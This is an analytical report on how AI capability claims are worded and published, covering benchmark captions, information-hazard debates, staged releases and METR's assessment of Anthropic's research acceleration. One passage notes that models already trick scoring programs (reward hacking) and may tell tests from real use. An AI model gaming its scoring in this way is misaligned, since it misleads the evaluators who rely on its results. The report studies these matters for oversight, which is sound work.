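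4. *Test the wording on readers.* The publisher can randomly show people the bare figure or the full caption and ask questions with known answers. With about 100 people per version, a test has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 60%.

The fourth step requires questions about content, because people may think they understand a figure when they don't. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) asked users of a benchmark dashboard to rate their own understanding out of five. Their ratings averaged 4.33 for knowing what a score represented, but 3.76 for understanding how the choice between an average and a worst-case result could change a ranking. These averages are consistent with a sample of only 21 people, and none of the questions tested whether the users' understanding was correct.

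*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a more useful design. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet that described an AI system in either human-like or neutral terms. Someone testing an indicator could replace the packets with two versions of a caption and add factual questions before and after.

### Rewriting a time-horizon claim

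Suppose a publisher wants to improve the claim "AI can now work on its own for 12 hours", based on METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The claim gives the wrong meaning of the hours and leaves out the success rate, the range and the type of work. A better caption would be:

Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though that length is a rough estimate and the true one is probably between 5 and 66 hours. The model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a person an hour and a half or less (METR, February 2026). It solved some of the hardest programming problems in the test, but METR did not test everyday projects such as getting a shelf installed, which involves choosing a design, hiring someone and checking the work.

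The hour and a half comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and is an upper limit, since no model had a longer 80% horizon in April. The example of a success comes from Lee's article.

The shelf example comes from Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who says that current AI is very bad at every part of that job. This is his judgement rather than a test result, so the caption says only that METR did not test the job. A publisher should test a model on the job before saying that it fails, and repeat the test with each new model, because an outdated claim of failure also misleads people.

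The caption is much longer than the original claim. If there is space for only one sentence, the first one after the heading should be used, with the range in brackets. It still corrects the two most serious errors, because readers learn from it whose 12 hours these are and that the model fails half the time.

### One figure or several

A single figure reaches more people because they can remember and repeat it, and newspapers can put it in a headline, but a set of figures is less likely to mislead readers. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of eight researchers who used leaderboards or had just encountered them, found that even computer scientists want the detail. It recommends reporting results separately for each field, because specialists in other sciences learned little about their own work from a model's coding score. Seven of the eight researchers also wanted prices.

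Suppose a single figure reaches a million people and makes the beliefs of 40% of them more accurate and those of 30% less accurate. The net gain is 100,000 people. A set of figures that reaches only 200,000 people, but improves the beliefs of 60% and worsens those of 10%, has the same net gain. At these rates, the single figure has the larger net gain if it reaches more than five times as many people. But if it misleads more people than it informs, reaching more people makes the result worse.

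One response to misunderstanding is to stop trying to reach general readers. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists the risk that users cannot connect scores with a system's real-world behavior. Its possible remedies include aiming the benchmark at professionals and stating publicly that it isn't a tool for consumers. That could work for a new specialist test, but it would do little for METR's chart, which investors and journalists already share without METR's help.

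As a compromise, the public website for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) starts with an "AI Nutrition Label" that summarises one model in plain language. Readers can then compare models by area or look up individual measures and the scenarios behind them. This suits visitors to the website, but a journalist will still copy only the label.

For that reason, the headline figure has to include the most important detail. "Half of 12-hour software tasks" is almost as easy to repeat as "12 hours", and dropping "half" changes the claim. A caveat is harder to remove when the sentence needs it to make sense, though Kwa may be right that hype removes every caveat. The range and the examples can go in the layer below.

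## Whether to publish what AI systems can do

A caption that makes an AI system's abilities clear to general readers also makes them clear to the developer's rivals and to people looking for a tool to misuse. Publishers therefore sometimes have to decide whether an accurate statement would do more harm than good.

The usual term for this problem is information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Exaggerated claims about AI can also cause harm, but the definition excludes them because they are false. Bostrom catalogues the possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so calling a fact an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

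### Four types of information hazard

Bostrom sorts information hazards by what spreads, and four of his types apply to statements about AI. Most of the AI examples below come from *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which lists things that staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, must not leak. Conjecture doesn't use Bostrom's labels, but its examples fit them well.

- *Data hazard.* Specific data create a risk if they spread, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Conjecture's example is code that trains neural networks faster.
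- *Idea hazard.* A general idea creates a risk even without detailed instructions. Conjecture lists a new theory that leads to faster training techniques.
- *Attention hazard.* Drawing attention to powerful ideas or data increases the risk even if they are already known. Conjecture's staff may not reveal that the company uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for faster training.
- *Signalling hazard.* What people say or do reveals something about them, and this creates a risk. AI companies might compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities to show that they have the most capable model, as one commenter feared in a LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*.

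A benchmark score contains no dangerous data, so its risks come mainly from ideas, attention and signalling. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

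### The case against publishing

One objection is that clear statements of what AI can do draw money and talent into the race to build more powerful AI. Conjecture wrote its policy to avoid speeding up the arrival of AGI. *Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a later paper by Bostrom, suggests that openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with rivals close behind might then lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down. METR's time-horizon chart makes this worry more plausible, since investors share the chart and some chief executives have changed their strategy because of what AI might soon do. But nobody seems to have measured how much investment such charts cause.

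Publishing what a system can do also shows rivals what is possible. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb made others more likely to succeed in building one. People planning harm must find a method that works among countless options, and a public warning that a system is unusually good at one of them shortens their search.

Warnings can also cause needless alarm or serve as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos and said the model was too good at hacking to release publicly. Governments and organisations around the world raised alarms. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of using fear to market the model and of using the hype to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group.

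Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he has reason to play down its claims. His accusation is also about Anthropic's motives, and a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Outside testing of the model would be better evidence than his argument. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most of those cases a less powerful model replies instead. Most people therefore got access to a model of this class within months, but not to the abilities that had caused the alarm.

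### The case for publishing

Lawmakers can't respond to abilities they don't know about. Many proposals for governing AI take the form "if a model can do this, the developer must do that", and Open Philanthropy notes that they all depend on accurate evaluations. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If one of them keeps its evaluation results secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has reached the point at which it promised to act.

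People also need time to prepare. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped that OpenAI's slow release of the language model GPT-2 would give the public time to adjust to a world where it is wise to mistrust more of what they read. The public could start adjusting in February 2019 because OpenAI had described the full model before outsiders could use it freely.

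Without publication, only developers know what their systems can do. They decide which abilities to mention to lawmakers, and critics can't check what they leave out. Secrecy can disadvantage safety researchers too. One LessWrong commenter thought that the first popular AI agents had surprised many of them in 2023, and feared that policies on information hazards would leave them uninformed while capability researchers kept sharing what they knew. The commenter still favoured keeping those policies on balance.

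Shared evidence could also help developers agree to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one frontier developer discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, all of them should pause certain work until they have analysed the danger and taken precautions. The developer that found the capabilities would have to tell the others and be believed, but it could show them the evidence in confidence. The proposal is therefore an argument for sharing results with rivals and perhaps regulators, and only indirectly for publishing them.

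### Christiano's argument about acceleration

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) gave the most detailed defence of publication in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He argued that the team should publish its tests, its results and its observations about what agents do well and badly, even if some details helped others build slightly better agents.

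Christiano accepts that publication could speed up AI. People who underestimate the models may invest more once they learn what the models can do, and researchers may use a clear account of an agent's weaknesses to fix them. But he argues that slower progress later would offset some of this speedup. In 2023 companies were investing billions in larger models and comparatively little in agents. If agents remained neglected, easy improvements would accumulate until stronger incentives led someone to make them all at once. Making some of these improvements earlier would leave fewer to make at that point.

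He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.9. He also thought that later days are worth more, because researchers will be able to study dangerous systems directly and governments will be paying attention. The net value of a one-day speed-up, measured in present days, is then:

net value = g × v − 1

Here g is the number of days regained later and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now.

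| Days regained (g) | Later day worth twice as much (v = 2) | Later day worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If g equals Christiano's central guess and a later day is worth twice as much as an earlier one, the speed-up breaks even. He thought a later day might well be worth more than that for policy, which is why he called himself ambivalent about acceleration rather than opposed to it.

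He weighed this harm against the value of understanding AI systems better. Developers who underestimate their systems may protect them too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. If he had overestimated the benefits fivefold and underestimated the harm by half, the benefits would at best equal the harm.

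His best reason for expecting publication to do much good and little harm is that it mostly informs people outside the field, since those who build language models already have a good feel for what the models can do. Enthusiasts are also already pushing so hard that more excitement adds little speed, whereas clear evidence has more effect on governments and company policies.

### Replies to Christiano

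The LessWrong commenters mainly disputed a separate claim, that agents built from language models are unusually safe because they work in steps that people can follow. One expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning instead, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Developers have since done much of this kind of training. Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). He was probably too optimistic, because METR's reviewers already have to correct for models that trick the scoring program.

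The case for publishing does not depend on that claim. Another commenter pointed out that someone could doubt that agents are safe and still want the public to better understand what they can do, and Christiano agreed that either reason was enough.

His estimate of regained time is probably out of date too. He noted that g should be below zero for heavily funded kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day gives no time back on average. AI companies now invest heavily in agents, so a speed-up today may regain no time. The case for publishing then has to rest on better understanding and on the limited effect that published results have on people already competing to develop AI.

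A commenter worried about competition suggested releasing only the best result on each task across all models. Someone at ARC Evals answered that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. An indicator built this way could show the level and speed of AI progress without giving companies a ranking to compete over. But regulators couldn't use it to tell which company's model was dangerous, and readers might think one system has abilities that are spread across several, as they can with Thompson's countdown.

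### GPT-2 and its staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, four partner institutions studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output.

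Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found some discussion of misuse, but very few explicit plans and no progress on carrying them out. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention after the announcement. That fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard, though the people discussing misuse had little technical skill. The team could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way.

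In August, before the nine-month delay ended, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated the model but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. He later led Conjecture, whose infohazard policy gives him the final say in many disputes.

It is hard to know whether the caution was worthwhile, because the lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-level threats were less immediate than they had thought, and that withholding the full model would no longer stop anyone determined.

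OpenAI's method became a common reference point. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing it after an unflattering report. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022, first offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, but the model itself leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Anthropic's handling of Mythos was similar to OpenAI's method, with a public warning, access for selected partners and a wider release with safeguards.

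### MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, went much further. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's director Nate Soares announced that the institute would keep most results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI wanted basic insights into how AI can reason and pursue goals, and nobody could predict whether those insights would make AI more powerful as well as safer. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole lines of thought, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time that MIRI preferred to spend on research. Soares expected substantial drawbacks too, including less outside feedback and more difficulty attracting researchers and donors.

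Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy as a source of data about the consequences of secrecy, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The policy has produced little such data, because outsiders can't judge the value of results they haven't seen. In 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader who welcomed the change in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. The change doesn't prove that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research, but an organisation trying to persuade the public needs evidence it can show. The 2018 policy is a weak precedent for hiding test scores, since it mainly covered ideas that might help people to build AI.

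Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, certain groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. New projects that could conceivably make AI more capable start as secret. Staff who are asked directly should admit that they are keeping something back and explain why.

The policy includes a calculation of how secrets become less safe as more people know them. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it drops to 21%. For 500 people with a 99% chance each, it is less than 1%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is a simplification, but a large developer should still expect that withholding an important ability will only delay its disclosure.

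There seems to be no public account of how well Conjecture's policy worked. A later LessWrong thread, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration and formally reviews difficult cases. This approach is more flexible than MIRI's rule, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

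### When publication helps defenders

Many of the arguments in the dispute over GPT-2 came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this practice does not carry over easily to AI. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. But criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no update can fix.

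In their framework, whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on what each side would have known anyway, whether it can use the information, and whether a good defence exists and can spread. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps someone build a bomb but not a better shelter. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold laboratories accountable, so someone could accept their conclusion and still decide to publish.

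Shevlane and Dafoe call the attackers who gain most a "Goldilocks zone". These attackers are capable enough to use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. The people in this zone change with what someone publishes:

| Published item | Who gains most |
|---|---|
| Scientific insight | Highly capable groups that had nearly found it |
| Code | Less capable groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper |
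| Trained model | Groups that can't afford to train their own |

A bare capability claim, such as a score on a hard test, contains none of these. It is probably most useful to well-funded developers who could build such a system but doubted that it was worth trying.

Models that find software flaws are an unusual case for this framework, because the harm occurs in the one field where Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often helps defenders. Fortune reports that Anthropic first gave cybersecurity professionals access to Mythos so they could strengthen their defences. Giving them access first makes sense if they can fix most of the flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

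### What a system can do and how to build it

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish saying what a system can do from explaining how it was made or how to repeat the result. MIRI's theories and most of Conjecture's examples concern how to build AI, while Christiano mainly wants to publish what AI can do. One LessWrong commenter made a similar distinction, considering it bad to publish training techniques but good to publish evaluation results.

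This distinction is enough to decide most ordinary cases. When anyone can use a model, rivals can learn little from its ECI score that they couldn't find out with a few days of testing, and the score contains no instructions for building a better model. Lawmakers and journalists gain much more from the score because they rarely have the time or skill to run those tests.

It fails when knowing that something works is enough to change a rival's plans. Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion project that would earn $3 billion if it worked. The company gives it a 20% chance, so the expected return is $0.6 billion and the company declines. Then a competitor announces a system that can do what the project was meant to achieve, without explaining how. The company now gives its own project a 60% chance, which raises the expected return to $1.8 billion, and goes ahead.

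The size of this effect depends on how surprising the announcement is. Rivals learn little from a new model that continues the ECI's rise of 14 points a year, because they expected it. Different people in AI also tend to come up with the same good ideas. Christiano recalls that several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step, within two months of GPT-3's release. Rivals would learn much more from a sudden jump far above the trend, but lawmakers would also need to hear about it most urgently.

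The distinction between results and methods also fails when readers need the method to understand the result. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two harness settings. The score would be misleading without those settings, but anyone who knows them can use them to build a better agent.

For someone who only wants to misuse a model, access matters more than instructions. If a model is on sale without safeguards, then "This model can find flaws in banking software" is almost all a criminal needs to know. If the model is available only inside a company, he learns what to look out for but can't use it yet.

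### A decision procedure

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can break into widely used software. The evaluator can decide what to publish by answering four questions.

1. *Who would learn what?* A public statement reaches lawmakers, the people who maintain the software, rival developers and criminals. Each group will notice different details, so the evaluator should consider them separately.
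2. *What did they know already?* Rivals may have similar results from their own models, while lawmakers may have no idea that this is possible. A LessWrong commenter would also discount anything that was going to happen soon regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of this, the excuse that another group will publish the result anyway, because every group could use it. They suggest asking which decision the whole field should adopt.
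3. *What could they do with it?* Maintainers can fix a flaw only if they know where it is. A criminal can exploit the same details if he has the skill or a suitable model. Lawmakers can act on the general finding.
4. *Would a less detailed statement keep the benefit?* The evaluator should compare several versions and give each group only as much detail as it can use well.

| Version of the statement | Benefit | Risk |
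|---|---|---|
| "The model is dangerously good at hacking" | Raises concern | Causes false alarm and can't be checked |
| "It broke into 8 of 10 widely used programs, and an outside team confirmed this" | Shows lawmakers how urgent the problem is | Tells rivals that it is possible |
| The same, with the programs and flaws named | Lets maintainers fix them | Gives attackers a list of targets |
| The same, with the prompts, harness and full records | Lets experts repeat the test | Shows others how to do it |

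In this case the evaluator could publish the second version, send the third to the maintainers, and show the fourth to a regulator or another evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws, the evaluator can publish the third version too. The vaguest version is not the safest, because it can cause panic and make readers suspect marketing. Disclosure laws may require some of these disclosures. A statement should indicate any omissions, as METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic did by marking the company's redactions.

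The procedure is quick for most public indicators. Anyone can test a released model, so its score seldom gives a rival or a criminal much new information, and the publisher can release the score along with the method used to produce it. The difficult cases are unexpected abilities in unreleased models, where revealing that the ability exists is hazardous however it is worded. The developer can still choose the timing, by telling governments and potential victims first and setting a date for telling everyone else. This gives defenders a head start and keeps the secret from becoming permanent by default.

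## How developers and evaluators state what their systems can do

A capability position is a developer's or outside evaluator's public statement of what an AI system can and cannot do. It may be a number, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes, or a label such as "Critical". Most capability positions come from developers describing their own models, including some models that nobody outside the company can use.

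### What a clear position contains

To judge a capability position, a reader needs the answers to six questions:

- *Which system?* A company may be describing its public product, an internal model, or the public product with its safeguards switched off.
- *Which tasks?* "Research" could mean fixing a bug or choosing what to study next.
- *Under what conditions?* These include the harness, the computing power and the amount of human help.
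- *How certain is the publisher?* A range or a probability is better than "may" or "likely".
- *Who checked?* It matters whether outsiders saw the evidence, who paid them and whether they needed permission to publish.
- *What did the publisher withhold?* Even if the details have to stay secret, the publisher can usually describe what kind of evidence is missing and why.

Suppose a company announces that its AI "can now do a researcher's work". A clear version, with invented numbers, would be: "Without human help, our unreleased model completed 12 of 40 research tasks that each take a specialist about a day. An outside team graded the results. We have not published the tasks so that we can reuse them."

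METR's *Featured Research* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that AI companies give it access to models and tokens (units of AI usage). The same page labels most of METR's assessments as partnerships with developers, but labels those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models as having no company involvement. Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but not to test one that anyone can download.

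### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is the most detailed outside account of a developer's internal progress. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

The AI Futures Project based its November forecasts on this assessment. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up (plausible range 1.3 to 3) applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

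The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that scores since October 2025 have been growing at "an estimated 1.9x the pre-October 2025 rate", with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, scores rise as much in one year as they previously did in almost two, with the interval running from 18 to 34 months. This interval covers only the index scores, while the wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement about the models' abilities on well-specified tasks.

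METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

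METR's statement and one Anthropic made in August can both be true, though they seem to differ. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compares the present pace with the past, while Anthropic compared it with the same company working without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would be 1.2. AI then makes the company about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

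METR gives reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Epoch AI found in April that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have accelerated. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. For example, if its score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9-fold, but it is only about 1.5-fold compared with a normal pace of 13. Todd similarly suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview might reflect Anthropic catching up after being behind on the ECI.

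However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI had sometimes understated the models' growing effect in the real world. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident about this either.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

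METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

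Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. In the text reproduced in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled everything. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements but still believed the pace had doubled.

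Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

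Zvi was less satisfied in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get it, but he wanted fewer of them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. He also thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures, which is possible, but readers can't check it.

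McCandlish gives a good reason for hiding training methods, but the redactions also removed much of METR's argument. In its March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) considered the scope, justification, balance and materiality of that report's redactions. Materiality is the problem in the present case, because Anthropic removed evidence that had shaped the conclusions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance.

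METR has published criticism of a developer it works with, which gives some reason to trust its judgement. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found a miscounted answer. Still, METR needs developers' permission to do such studies, which is a reason for caution.

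Anthropic's interest in the result is hard to interpret. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Investors might welcome a finding that its models are improving twice as fast, but it could also alarm regulators.

Future reports may contain more evidence. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November study, which McCandlish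 described as separate from this arrangement, had much broader redaction terms.

### Developers' own measures of automation

Developers also publish figures on how much of their work AI does, but the figures in the table measure different things.

| Measure | Latest value | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | 26% (August 2026) | AI research work that Claude leads under human supervision | The effect on the speed of research |
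| Anthropic's code per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | Lines of code added to the company's software | The quality and usefulness of the code |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | 12 times as productive (October 2026) | How productive people feel with AI | Delays elsewhere in the company |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Achieved (September 2026) | Well-defined research tasks of a few days | How often the AI needs help |
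| Google's AI-generated code | 50% of new code (2026) | Code that AI produces | The work of planning and reviewing it |

The R&D Automation Index rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% six months later, but that rise doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose the index measures shares of the time that people would need without AI. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% without help, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates imply a larger speedup, of about 1.7 times. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from AI assistance with work that people still lead, which the index does not count.

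Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. If those models tend to overrate Claude's contribution, the index will be too high, and it could rise when Anthropic changes the rater. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample and publishing how often they agreed with the models. Until then, extrapolating the index is risky. Todd does so in a post quoted by Zvi, and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

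The share of code written by AI is even easier to misread. An engineer can spend an hour deciding what a program should do, have AI write 500 lines in a minute, and spend another hour checking them. AI wrote all of the code but saved the engineer only the time it would have taken to type it. So a developer that reports that AI writes "50% of new code" is not claiming that it needs half as many engineers.

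Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that eight times as many lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) tries to work out how large the gain could be. He finds that if the new lines are as useful as the old ones, standard economic models all imply that researchers more than doubled their output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

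A simple model shows why eight times as much code would raise research output by much less than eightfold. Suppose output equals code raised to the power a, multiplied by everything else raised to the power 1 − a, where a is the importance of code. If everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8ᵃ, which is about 2.8 when a = 1/2 and exactly 2 when a = 1/3. If only half of that code is useful, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the gains in output drop to 2-fold and about 1.6-fold.

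Staff estimates are the weakest of these measures. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

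METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI changes the value of their work. The median estimate was that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied. It suspects that they remembered earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. If so, most people who don't know about this error probably give estimates that are too high.

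Even when engineers accurately estimate their own speedup, it can be far larger than the company's. Suppose a project takes six days of coding and four days of waiting for a model to train. If coding becomes 12 times as fast, it takes half a day, and the project takes 4.5 days instead of 10. The project is then only about 2.2 times as fast, even though the engineers correctly report that they code 12 times as fast.

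OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important because, by OpenAI's figures for October, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and tasks lasting several days should be harder. Someone who hears "intern" may picture a junior colleague who learns the job and can soon work alone. A clearer announcement would have given the share of multi-day tasks that the system completed and how often a person had to step in.

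### Safety thresholds in plain words

In their safety policies, developers set thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Announcements about these thresholds are meant for specialists, but newspapers repeat the labels to the general public.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A lay reader could learn from this that OpenAI's tests no longer gave it enough reassurance, but not how likely the company thought that outcome was, because people can say they can't rule out a danger whether they put it at 5% or 60%. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The company had gone from leaving a possibility open to making a judgement, though many readers may have remembered only the word "critical" from both announcements.

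In the 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives two ways for a model to earn the Critical label in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The label does not show which of the two applies or how often the model succeeds.

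The announcement "GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity" could become:

OpenAI believes that GPT-6 Astra, without its safeguards, can attack well-protected computer systems with little or no human help. The version sold to the public refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

Readers can answer the first three of the six questions reasonably well from this wording. For the fourth, OpenAI would have to add a result, such as how many test systems Astra tried to break into and how many of them it broke into.

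Anthropic's labels for chemical and biological weapons are harder to understand. CB-1 concerns known types of weapon and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In the June 2026 system card (a technical document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could give serious help to capable groups. But Anthropic judged that the model did not give enough help with novel weapons to cross the CB-2 threshold. Someone who read only one of these statements might think that the model could design a new plague, or that it was harmless in this field.

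Labels can also stay the same while the evidence behind them gets weaker. In its August risk report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic could have made this change visible by publishing its confidence beside each rating.

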